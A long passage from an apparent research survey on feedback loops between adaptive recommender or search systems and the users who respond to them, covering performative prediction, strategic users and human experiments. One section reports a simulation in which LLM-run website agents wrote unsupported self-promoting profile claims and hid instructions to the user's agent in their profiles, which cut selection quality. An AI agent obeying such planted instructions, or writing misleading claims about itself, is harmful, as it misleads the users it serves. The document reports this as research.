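The same difference between reacting to users and anticipating them appears whenever a prediction affects what it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish two goals for such a model. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error on the data its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of all available models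 when each is judged on the data its own use would produce.

If the data come from users who best-respond to the model, a stable model and the users' response form a Nash equilibrium. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the optimal model as the leader's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The optimal model's error is never higher than a stable model's.

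An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. A model predicts an event in two groups of equal size, giving it probability 0.5 + θ in the first group and 0.5 − θ in the second. The event's true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ in the first group and 0.3 − 0.2θ in the second, so raising the prediction for a group also raises the true probability in that group.

Retraining sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. The average squared error is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

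| Model | θ | Predicted probability, first group | True probability, first group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are more extreme than the true frequencies, but they push the outcomes further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. If the company kept retraining the optimal model, θ would fall back towards 0.25, first to 0.267 and then to 0.253.

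The optimal model is best only by the company's measure of error. If the event is a default, the optimal model leads to more defaults than the stable one in the first group and fewer in the second, so customers in the first group would be better off with the stable model.

The gap in error is small here. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must be close together if the data doesn't respond too strongly to the model and the loss curves upwards enough as the model's parameters change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, giving an example in which a stable model is the worst one available.

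In a version of their example with simple numbers, a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1. Using the model produces a data point z = 0.75θ, and the model's loss is θ²/2 − θz. For a fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model approaches 0. But once z responds to θ, the loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. If a company started at the optimum of 1 and kept retraining, each step would reduce the loss on the latest data, but the loss after the data responded would rise from −0.25 to −0.14, then to −0.08, and eventually toward 0.

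Companies still have practical reasons to aim for stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable models are easier to find and certify, and that researchers often use stability as a stand-in for optimality. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may not converge, or may reach a stable model that is suboptimal and possibly unfair. To find the optimum, a company needs to know how people would respond to models it has not yet used, which it generally cannot learn from its existing data. Miller and colleagues propose first learning how the data change in response to the model, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted loss. This kind of exploration can help because it tests a whole policy along with the response to it.

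### Users who steer the system

Users can also anticipate how the system will respond. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead they must plan to benefit from this. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item but then stays with it on impulse. The algorithm maximises engagement, so it favours the items that hold users longest, even if they would prefer to see others.

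Take a person who wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer. Calm music is worth 10 to this person and the singer 8, but the person listens to the singer for twice as long. If the singer is the algorithm's default choice, the person can accept 8 every time, or refuse once, earn nothing in that round, and get 10 from then on. With a discount factor of γ, refusing is better when

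10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ), or γ > 0.8.

Shirali measures foresight by the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), so this person needs a horizon of more than five interactions. In general, the critical horizon is the value of the preferred item divided by the difference between the two items' values. If the singer were worth 9, the critical horizon would be ten interactions. A person therefore needs the most foresight when the tempting item is almost as good as the preferred one, although they then lose little in each round by failing to steer. If the person's horizon is shorter than the critical one, the algorithm keeps recommending the singer and the person keeps accepting.

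Other users affect the result. If enough people want calm music and would refuse the singer, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start, so nobody has to refuse.

A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the critical horizon. Suppose the click lowers the person's payoff by 1. The person can click and still listen to the singer slightly less than half the time, so the algorithm gains less from the singer than from calm music. The person then gets about 4 − 1 = 3 in the first round instead of nothing, and the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. If the singer is worth 9, the horizon falls from 10 to 6.5. The click shows what the person wants, so they no longer have to give up the singer completely to communicate it.

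These figures assume the algorithm already knows how each kind of user behaves and can interpret a single refusal correctly. If the algorithm needed ten refusals, a person who valued the singer at 8 would need a horizon of about 45 interactions. Shirali also assumes that people know what each item is worth to them.

Steering works here because the music listener responds to each recommendation, so the algorithm earns less from the singer than from calm music. Committing first did not help the user in the exploit/serve game, where the user chooses without seeing the system's action and cannot make exploitation less profitable than service.

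### When steering corrupts the data

Steering can benefit the platform too, at least for a while. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) compares naive users, who click on whatever they like, with strategic users, who consider how their clicks will affect later recommendations. The platform in the paper sorts people into three types: those who watch only horror films, only comedies, or both.

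Suppose a user likes eight of ten horror films and two of ten comedies. A naive user clicks on all ten films they like, so the platform infers that they watch both genres and recommends equal numbers of each. The user then likes half the recommendations. A strategic user ignores the two comedies they like. The platform infers that this user watches only horror and recommends only horror films, 80% of which the user likes. The platform earns 1 for each click, so its average payoff per recommendation also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, leaving aside a small share of random recommendations.

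Cen and colleagues prove that when the platform and the user have the same payoff, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff under a fixed algorithm. Nor does it in the film example, where their interests overlap only partly because the platform also profits from clicks on films the user dislikes.

Problems arise when the platform uses the data for something else. Its records suggest that the user never watches comedies, so it would predict no clicks at all if horror films were removed, although the user likes one comedy in five. This mistake resembles the wrong beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium, since nothing that happens under the current algorithm contradicts it.

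Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can reverse a decision. In one case, a platform predicts that showing less toxic content will lower its payoff, but the payoff would rise because users would change what they click on. Even a small change to the algorithm can make the predictions badly wrong. A more detailed set of user types can also lower the platform's payoff by removing the simple category that users relied on to get better recommendations.

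Tracking behaviour that users do not consciously control, such as how long they pause on a post, may not avoid the problem, because users who find out have a reason to change that behaviour too. Cen and colleagues instead recommend algorithms that give users no reason to act strategically and guarantee them a minimum payoff. They suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. In the film example, a button for "I like this, but don't show me more comedies" would let the user click honestly without spoiling later recommendations.

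### Learning from users who expect it

If users know that the system will act on what it learns, they may try to reveal nothing useful. Pricing is the standard example. Suppose a buyer values a product at either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and may buy one unit in each of two rounds. A seller who always charges 3 earns an average of 1.5 per round. Another seller charges 3 first and drops the price to 1 after a refusal, to try to learn the buyer's value. A buyer who values the product at 3 refuses the first offer in order to gain 2 in the second round. Both kinds of buyer wait for the lower price, and the seller earns 1 over the two rounds instead of 3.

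In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call the general result the No Learning Theorem. When the buyer is patient and has a fixed private value, no policy that adjusts the price to past purchases earns more than charging the best single price every time.

They find that pricing is an exception, and that in most Stackelberg games a leader can gain by learning about a fully strategic follower. For games with randomly drawn payoffs, they prove that, under a condition on the distribution, the probability that the leader can gain this way approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. A likely reason is that every buyer wants the lowest price, so a buyer with a high value gains nothing by revealing it. In other games, users want different things, and the system can reward them for revealing what they prefer.

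The leader must still commit to how it will use the information. Without a commitment, people hide what they know for fear the leader will use it against them, as when workers produce less so that their employer will not raise the target. Albert and colleagues also measure the leader's average payoff over possible follower types, whereas earlier work that judged policies by their worst case found that learning did not help. Albert and colleagues' result does not imply that followers benefit, and payoffs in real markets are not random, so a given platform could still resemble the pricing case.

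Finding the best learning policy is computationally hard in general. In the paper's simulations, a simpler policy, which learns during the first few rounds and then uses what it has learned, performs nearly as well as the best one.

### Learning rules that reward too little effort

A standard learning rule can give people poor incentives even if they have nothing to hide. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026) model producers who compete to have a recommender show their content. Better content takes more effort and improves only a producer's later chances of being recommended. The platform uses a version of one of two learning rules, Hedge or EXP3. Under Hedge, a producer's probability of being recommended rises exponentially with the quality of their past content. EXP3 does the same when the platform sees only the quality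 of the content it recommended.

The learning rate in these rules usually falls over time, so that a few unusual results do not change the recommendations much. But one excellent video then barely changes them either. Producers who value later rounds less than the present one eventually gain too little from extra effort to justify it. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that effort approaches zero in every equilibrium among the producers.

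Their bound for Hedge shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a recommendation adds 1 to a producer's payoff, effort p subtracts p², and producers value each round at 90% of the one before. If the learning rate in round t is 1/√t, effort cannot exceed about 9/√t. This limit is 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million.

The viewers and the platform lose, but the producers may not. If all producers make equally little effort, they still share the same number of recommendations and avoid the extra work of making better content. More effort might not make everyone better off, so this equilibrium need not be suboptimal in the strict sense used for the exploit/serve game. It still shows that an algorithm with good guarantees against fixed behaviour can do badly once people respond to it.

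Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues restore effort by changing the rule so that the platform punishes producers whose content falls below a standard. Effort then no longer fades over time, but the level the rule can sustain falls as the number of producers rises. The punishment works like the user's threat to withhold in the repeated game, but here the system makes the threat and commits to it in advance. A more elaborate version also accounts for viewers' differing tastes. The model assumes that producers plan all their content at the start, so it does not cover producers who react to their own successes and failures.

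### When a misaligned assistant helps more

Aligning the system's preferences more closely with the user's does not always help the user. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that shortlists options for a person to choose from. People do not always recognise which option is best for them, so an assistant can help by leaving out the options they tend to confuse with the best one.

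In their example, Alice chooses among three routes. Only the first has any value to her, though she ranks the second above the third. One time in ten she mistakes the second for the first, so on her own she picks the right route 90% of the time. An assistant that shares her ranking would shortlist the first two routes and leave her success rate at 90%. An assistant that wrongly prefers the third route to the second would shortlist the first and third. Alice never confuses those two, so she would always pick the right one.

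The benefit comes from the assistant and Alice making different mistakes, and it depends on the best route being on the shortlist. If the assistant preferred both other routes to the best one, Alice could never choose correctly. The assistant in this model also has a fixed ranking and gains nothing by misleading her, so the disagreement is milder than in the exploit/serve game, where the system gains directly by making the user worse off.

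Song and colleagues also consider one assistant serving many people with different preferences. An assistant can maximise their average payoff without randomising. But in some cases, it must vary its shortlists at random to leave every type of person better off than they would be choosing alone. Randomising lets it sometimes include one group's favourite option, which a fixed shortlist might always omit.

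## Simulations of systems and users that both adapt

Most of the models so far give each side only a few actions or assume that one side responds perfectly. A simulation can give both sides thousands of actions and let them learn by trial and error, but its designer must still decide how the simulated user learns.

### A search system with a learning user

In *How Do Humans and Data Systems Establish a Common Query Language?*, McCamish, Ghadakchi and colleagues (2018) simulated two search systems with the same population of users. One system used UCB-1, a standard form of the UCB rule, and the other used Roth–Erev learning. The users also kept learning by the Roth–Erev rule. They started with a strategy fitted to about 43 hours of Yahoo searches, so that their initial habits would be realistic. The sample contains 12,323 interactions by 4,056 people, with 341 queries and 151 intents. The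 simulation treats all these people as one player.

The simulation ran for a million interactions. In each one, it drew an intent at random, favoring common ones, and the user typed a query for it. The system returned ten answers, and the user clicked on the highest-ranked relevant one. Every query had 4,521 candidate answers, and the system started with no information about any of them.

The measure of success was the reciprocal rank, which is 1/r when the first relevant answer is in position r and 0 when the list contains none. For example, it is 0.25 when the first relevant answer is in fourth place. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all searches. Nearly every query had a single relevant answer, so a system that picked ten answers at random would have an MRR of about 0.0006.

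McCamish and colleagues plot the MRR over time rather than listing values. The Roth–Erev system reached a higher MRR than UCB-1 and kept improving throughout the million interactions, while UCB-1 improved much more slowly. In *The Data Interaction Game*, a set of conference slides, McCamish, Ghadakchi and colleagues argue that a user's learning does not always help, even when the user and the system share a goal, because a system built for users with fixed habits cannot work out what users want while those habits are changing.

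### Why UCB-1 fell behind

The UCB-1 algorithm assumes that users have fixed habits. McCamish and colleagues observe that it settles on a set of answers quite early. The user and the system may then stabilise in a poor state.

They illustrate this with the case described earlier, in which a user who has typed two queries for one intent tries one of them for a second intent. By then, UCB-1 is unlikely to return the answer for the second intent. A Roth–Erev system changes its strategy more gradually, so they expect it to be much more likely to adapt.

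Whether it does depends on the settings. Suppose the user has typed one of the queries 1,000 times, always for the first intent, and now tries it ten times for the second intent.

- UCB-1 with α = 1 has shown the second answer about 12 times and would not normally show it again for another 440 searches. All ten attempts fail.
- A Roth–Erev system whose urn began with one ball for each answer now shows the second answer in about one search in 1,000. The ten attempts will almost certainly fail here too.
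- A Roth–Erev system whose urn began with 1,000 balls for each answer still shows the second answer in about 39% of searches, so the user soon succeeds. But this system gave the wrong answer in about 44% of the first 1,000 searches.

Roth–Erev learning therefore stays flexible only while the rewards it has added are small compared with the urn's starting contents. They probably were in the search simulation, because each query's urn had to hold balls for 4,521 answers.

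McCamish and colleagues may have put UCB-1 at a disadvantage by the way they chose α, which controls how much it explores. They set α using half of the intents and 10,000 interactions, then compared the two systems on the other half over a million interactions. A value that suits 10,000 interactions may give too little exploration for a run 100 times as long.

### The price of wider exploration

Because the Roth–Erev system explores more, it can take longer to become useful. When it picks ten of 4,521 answers at random, the right one appears about once in every 450 searches on that query. If each answer starts with a weight of 1 and a success adds 1, the first success only raises the right answer's share of the total weight from 1 in 4,521 to 2 in 4,522.

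McCamish and colleagues shortened the slow start by making each reward three or six times larger until user satisfaction passed a threshold, then returning it to normal. They warn that larger early rewards could reduce exploration and make the system behave like UCB-1, although they did not see this happen. In an urn model, a sixfold reward has the same effect as starting with a sixth as many balls.

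They also suggest training the system on old searches beforehand, or starting with UCB-1 and switching to Roth–Erev learning once users give enough positive feedback. A possible drawback of starting with UCB-1 is that users might keep habits they formed before the switch.

McCamish and colleagues analyse the game's equilibria separately and do not test whether the simulated players reached one. UCB-1's lower MRR could mean that the two sides were stuck, or only that they were still improving slowly. This is easy to check in a simulation, which stores both strategies. One could hold each fixed in turn and calculate how much the other player could gain by changing.

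### Websites that rewrite their own descriptions

When an AI agent searches on a person's behalf, it may have to choose which websites to query before it sees any of their documents. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which the agent chooses by reading short profiles that the websites write themselves. Their incentives are misaligned because the agent is looking for relevant documents, while each website is trying to be cited prominently in the final answer.

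The market has 100 websites, each with its own software agent. Each round covers one day. For each request, the user's agent picks websites, receives their documents and cites some of them. After each round, ten of the website agents revise their website's profile using only its own records. They cannot see competitors' profiles or the requests for which the user's agent did not pick their website. The other 90 profiles never change. The main simulation replays 60 days of real search requests, of which 4,675 count towards the results. The language model DeepSeek V4-Flash plays all the agents.

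| | Quality of website selection (0–100) | Exposure of the ten adaptive websites |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles fixed | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten websites rewrite their profiles | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting, with selection based partly on past results | 52.80 | 7.34 |

The quality score compares the top five websites chosen with the best possible ranking. Exposure is the websites' share of citations, weighted by position and added up over 100 requests. Rewriting raised exposure by almost half and lowered quality by 1.25 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.83).

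One website in the simulation, Academia.edu, added a line to its profile recommending itself for requests about research and sustainability. The user's agent then chose it for a question about the history of golf tourism in Spain, although the site had repeatedly failed to supply a cited document for similar requests. A website can keep such a claim because it still gets the site chosen, and the user's agent cannot check the claim before choosing.

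The profiles eventually almost stopped changing. The average adaptive website changed the set of terms in its profile on 38.9% of the days in the first third of the run, but on only 2.5% of the last 20 days. Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium, meaning that the profiles stay nearly the same when the websites keep applying the same rewriting method. They distinguish it from a Nash equilibrium, which they would have to test for by changing one website's method while the others kept theirs.

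In their other experiments, four alternative ways of writing profiles brought the websites less exposure than continual rewriting. But when all ten websites hid instructions to the user's agent in their profiles, they got 2.38 times as much exposure as with ordinary rewriting, and selection quality fell by a further 6.01 points. This suggests that, unless the platform screens out such instructions, the websites could get more exposure than the stable profiles give them, at least if all ten change together.

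The user's agent also does not learn in this version, since it applies the same selection rule every day. Guo and colleagues then let selection depend on past results. If a website's documents earned a citation for a similar request, the user's agent sees that evidence beside the profile. If a website has revised its profile and failed at least twice on similar requests without ever earning a citation, the platform removes it from the current selection. At the end of the run, the share of profile claims unsupported by past results was 43.8% lower than with unchecked rewriting.

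Both sides did better under this policy than with fixed profiles. But the adaptive websites had slightly less exposure than with unchecked rewriting, so the main simulation does not show that unchecked rewriting led to a suboptimal outcome in the strict sense. A 30-day test offers better evidence, because the policy raised both quality, from 51.01 to 53.27, and exposure, from 5.19 to 5.99.

The harm from unchecked rewriting varied. In two more 60-day runs, quality was 0.40 and 1.15 points lower than in the original run with fixed profiles. When Guo and colleagues used a Qwen model for the agents in the 30-day test, rewriting did not lower quality.

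### Leading a partner to a better convention

In the 4.1 equilibrium, one player has to accept a lower payoff and persist until the other responds. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent to do this when its partner can follow. The agent and its partner receive the same reward, so their incentives are aligned.

The researchers first produce agents that each stick to one convention, or way of coordinating. They then train followers that can adapt to some of these conventions but not others. The final agent trains with both groups, so it has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and when to give up and follow the partner instead.

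The researchers tested the agent in a repeated matching game, where the players have to choose the same action, and a rendezvous game, where they have to move to the same landmark. Each game has a version in which all conventions are equally valuable and another in which some are worth more than others. Partners either kept to one convention or could follow several.

The first of three baselines trains only with partners that stick to one convention. The second, Fictitious Co-Play, adds copies of these partners that sometimes act at random. The third, SyKLRBR, trains agents in successive levels that respond to one another. The table shows the reward earned with each partner, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over three training runs, for the versions in which some conventions are worth more than others.

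| Game | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Keeps to one convention | 59.7 | 47.8 |
| Matching | Can follow several | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Matching | Copy of the same agent | 60.4 | 91.7 |
| Rendezvous | Keeps to one convention | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Rendezvous | Can follow several | 88.8 | 81.1 |
| Rendezvous | Copy of the same agent | 65.4 | 63.9 |

ConventionPlay's advantage with flexible partners comes from testing whether they will follow. In the rendezvous game, its agent heads first for the most valuable landmark and then for the second most valuable. If the partner does not adapt, the agent goes to the partner's landmark. The baselines often settle for the first convention that works, even when the partner could have followed a better one. When all conventions were equally valuable, there was less to gain by leading, and ConventionPlay scored within three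 percentage points of the best baseline with both kinds of partner.

The agent's low score when paired with a copy of itself in the matching game suggests that a system may do poorly when its users also try to lead. Sriraman and colleagues do not explain this result, but two agents that both persist with their own choice could easily take longer to agree. The flexible partners in these tests adapt only within an episode. Their underlying policy is fixed, so they have no habits that change over months of use.

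### Training with partners who adapt

Two partners can also fail to coordinate when each waits for the other to lead. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players choose among three recipes without communicating, and each recipe needs an ingredient from each player. They play five episodes in a row, so each can adapt to what the other did in earlier episodes.

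When two learning agents were trained together to prepare them for adaptive partners, they succeeded in 100% of episodes with each other but in only 18.75% with partners from other training runs. Agents from different runs could fail together even when both had learned the same recipe, which suggests that they relied on private signals.

NestRL instead trains the agent in stages. It begins with simple partners that each stick to one recipe, then trains followers to adapt to them. The final agent learns to work with these followers, whose policies stay fixed during its training so that the two cannot develop a private code.

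Biswas and colleagues tested the agent with followers from separate training runs. It succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% for an agent of the same design trained only with partners that stick to one recipe. Five other agent designs also improved, one from 35% to 92%. The choice of training partners therefore mattered more than the details of the NestRL design.

The comparison agents had succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that stick to one recipe, but that test gave little indication of how they would do with adaptive partners. They had learned to wait for the partner to choose a recipe, so they often deadlocked with followers, who also wait. They committed to a recipe first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, compared with 79.6% for the NestRL agent. When the NestRL agent led, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time.

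In a harder version, each partner could prepare only some of the recipes. The NestRL agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how the partner reacted before committing to a recipe. It succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 41% for the best of the other designs. Those designs kept their original training, so the difference could be due to the design, the training partners, or both.

Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, a rival agent, and results with NestRL improved over successive episodes. PACE again had its original training, not the staged training that raised its success rate from 56% to 83% in the simulations. With staged training, it might have done much better with people too.

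The Overcooked experiments count completing any of the three recipes as a success, so they measure whether the players coordinate at all, not whether they can leave a poor equilibrium for a better one.

### How much depends on the simulated user

Researchers can use simulations to replay the same requests while changing one learning rule, and to inspect both players' strategies directly. This can show that a particular pair of rules leads to a poor outcome, and often why. Real users may learn by different rules, however, so simulations cannot establish how common that outcome is among them.

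Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that any learning algorithm may fail to cooperate with some adaptive partners in a repeated coordination game. A good result in simulation therefore applies to a particular class of partners. ConventionPlay and NestRL both tested the agent with adaptive partners produced by the same kind of training as its practice partners. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways, and their experiment with 25 people is a first check on this.

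How fast users learn can also matter as much as the rule they follow, and may be one reason the two cheap-talk simulations described earlier differ on the effects of slow cooling.

In the search simulation, the rule by which users learn could affect which system does better. Roth–Erev learning fitted the 43-hour Yahoo sample best, but only narrowly. McCamish and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.1827 for it and 0.1876 for a simpler rule called win-keep/lose-randomize, under which a user keeps any query that has worked for an intent and otherwise picks one at random. Once such users had found a working query for each intent, their habits would stop changing. UCB-1 assumes fixed habits, so it might then do much better, and its quick start would matter more. Repeating the million interactions with these users would show how much of the Roth–Erev system's lead depends on users who learn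 as it does.

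## Controlled experiments with people

Experiments with people show how real users respond to a system that is also learning, although researchers usually choose what each side is trying to achieve. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed research on people and software agents that learn together, and both sides adapted in about 84% of the studies. Several of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and many examined trust or team performance rather than equilibria. To show that a system and its users are stuck in a suboptimal equilibrium, an experiment must let both sides learn, continue until they stop changing, and establish that a better outcome was available.

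### A game with known equilibria

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments on a game whose equilibria the researchers had calculated in advance. Each experiment had 20 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. A journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

The participant moves a cursor left or right, which sets a number h between −1 and 1, while the system sets a number m. A bar on the screen shows the participant's current cost, and the participant's task is to keep the bar as small as possible. The display does not show m. The two costs are:

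- participant: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- system: ½m² + h² − hm

The incentives are misaligned because the participant's cost is lowest when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, while the system's is lowest when both are 0.

Setting the derivative of each cost to zero gives the best responses, which are m = h for the system and h = m/3 − 2/15 for the participant. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, so this is the only Nash equilibrium. If the system always responds with m = h, the participant's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The Stackelberg equilibrium with the participant as leader is therefore h = m = 0.2.

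| Outcome | h | m | Participant's cost | System's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, participant leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| System's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| A compromise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.010 |

The Nash equilibrium is suboptimal because the Stackelberg equilibrium has a lower cost for the participant and the same cost for the system. The compromise in the last row is better for both sides than any of the first three outcomes, but it is not an equilibrium.

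### How the system's speed changes the outcome

In the first experiment, the system used gradient descent, which means that it kept moving m in the direction that lowered its own cost:

new m = m − α(m − h).

The adaptation rate α determines how quickly m follows h. The system updated m 60 times a second, so with α = 1 it copied the participant almost instantly, and with α = 0.003 it took about four seconds to close half the gap between m and h. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates between 0 and 1, in random order. The software sometimes reversed left and right so that participants could not memorise where the bar was smallest.

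Play moved from the Nash equilibrium at m's slowest adaptation rate to the Stackelberg equilibrium at its fastest. When m stays still, the participant can only choose the best h for that m. When m responds immediately, moving the cursor to the right also raises m, which lowers the participant's cost, so the bar is smallest at h = 0.2. As in the theory of order of play, the side that adapts more slowly leads. Participants did not need to know that they were leading or that the system was reacting to them.

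Chasnov and colleagues point out that if both sides had used gradient descent, changing the system's speed would not have changed where play could settle. Participants responded to the whole effect of moving the cursor, including the system's reaction, whereas under gradient descent they would have treated m as fixed at each step.

Faster adaptation therefore moved people out of a suboptimal equilibrium. It lowered the participant's predicted cost by 44% and left the system's unchanged.

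The evidence for the Nash equilibrium itself is weaker. At the slowest rate, α was 0, so the system was not learning. The researchers had fixed m at −0.2, its Nash value, so this condition shows only that people best-respond to a constant. A system that chose its constant by measuring its cost after people had adapted would choose −0.08 instead, and participants' best response would be −0.16. The costs would then be 0.108 for the participant and 0.016 for the system, both lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

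### When the system models the participant

In the second experiment, the system followed the rule m = Lh + constant, where the slope L determines how strongly m responds to h, starting with L = 1. Before each update, it played two 20-second trials with slightly different constants and used the changes in h and m to estimate the participant's slope, which is how much h changes when m rises by one unit. It then chose the best L, assuming the participant's slope would stay the same.

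When L is 1, the participant's predicted slope is −0.2, and the system's best reply is to raise L to about 1.17. This changes the participant's slope, so the system raises L again, to 1.26, then 1.30, gradually approaching 1.35. At 1.35, each side's expectation of how the other will react is correct. Economists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*.

Over ten rounds of estimation, play shifted towards this equilibrium. The participant's predicted cost fell from 0.080 to 0.060, while the system's rose from 0.020 to 0.043. Modelling the participant left the system worse off because the system treated the participant's slope as fixed, even though its own changes to L were altering that slope.

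### When the system tests its own policy

In the third experiment, the system adjusted L without modeling the participant. It tried two nearby values of L in successive trials, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. This method accounts for the participant's reaction because the system measured each cost while the participant was responding to the new slope.

The predicted slope falls from 1 to 5/11, or about 0.45. If m = (5/11)h, the two terms in the participant's cost that favour moving the cursor in one direction cancel out:

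(2/15)h − (22/75)(5/11)h = 0.

The remaining terms are smallest at h = 0. The participant therefore reaches the system's ideal outcome just by making the bar as small as possible. Chasnov and colleagues call this a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower rather than to a single action.

The system's predicted cost falls from 0.020 to 0, while the participant's rises from 0.080 to 0.096. Both would still be better off than at the Nash equilibrium. The system's optimum is also the only equilibrium in the three experiments for which no other outcome is better for both sides. Escaping a suboptimal equilibrium can therefore leave a user worse off than they would be at another equilibrium.

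Chasnov and colleagues suggest that participants could reduce the system's advantage by reasoning about policies too. The participants had little opportunity to do so, because they had only 20 short trials and could not see m.

### How closely people matched the predictions

The effect sizes in the supplement make it possible to work out the participants' approximate average actions.

| Condition | Predicted h | Approximate average h |
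|---|---|---|
| First experiment, slowest rate | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| First experiment, fastest rate | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, final round | 0.276 | 0.25 |
| Third experiment, final round | 0 | 0.04 |

The changes between equilibria are large and in the predicted directions. The evidence that play reached the exact equilibria is less consistent, partly because Chasnov and colleagues treat a non-significant difference as agreement with the theory, although a test with only 20 people can easily miss a real difference. The agreement is convincing in the first experiment because the averages are very close to the predictions. In the second, both sides' final actions differed significantly from the predictions, but the final slopes did not.

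In the third experiment, the test of whether the final h differed from 0 gave P = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The published test statistics are about three times the effect sizes, the ratio expected for nine data points, but Chasnov and colleagues report 20 participants. With 20 data points and the same effect size, the difference would be significant. The experiment shows that a system can steer people most of the way to its optimum, but not that they end up exactly there.

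The setting was also artificial. Each side controlled one number, the researchers assigned the participants' costs, and everyone received $2 however well they did. Real users may know their own costs less precisely, and they can often see what a system is doing.

Some of these limits matter less than others. Chasnov and colleagues repeated all three experiments with differently shaped cost functions, again with 20 people in each, and found the same shifts. Isa (2024) simulated a game in which one player controls 64 numbers and the other 128, and slow adaptation again led towards the Nash equilibrium and fast adaptation towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. But both players were algorithms, and a person might find it much harder to work out how 64 controls affect the result. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a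 follow-up with people, in which the system's adaptation speed and the display of costs both affected the outcome.

### Leaving a worse outcome for a better one

Two people can also settle on an outcome that a single decision-maker would avoid. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks for pairs of people, with no learning system involved. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Pairs mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium. When one person played both roles, using one hand for each, they found the cooperative solution. The better outcome was therefore physically possible, and the pairs missed it because two people controlled the movements separately.

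People may try to lead a learning system to a better equilibrium. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment in which people played stag hunt on a board with software agents. Some agents learned from rewards and costs, while others always hunted stag, always hunted hare, acted randomly or followed a simple rule. People took longer over their moves with the learning agents and, in games they lost, followed longer paths across the board. The researchers suggest that participants may have been trying to guide the agents towards stag, which is what a user must do to leave the 4.1 equilibrium. But people could also have moved this way because they found the learning agents harder to predict.

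Another experiment found a better outcome than people reached on their own, but did not test whether they were stuck. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pairs controlled a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. Whoever crossed first earned a bonus, players lost points for changing speed, and a collision brought a large penalty for both. Pairs made up of a person and an AI model that followed three principles drawn from successful human crossings scored 43% more in total than pairs of people. The researchers rotated partners and concealed their identities to limit learning from one round to the next, so the lower score of human pairs does not show that they had settled on a poor equilibrium.

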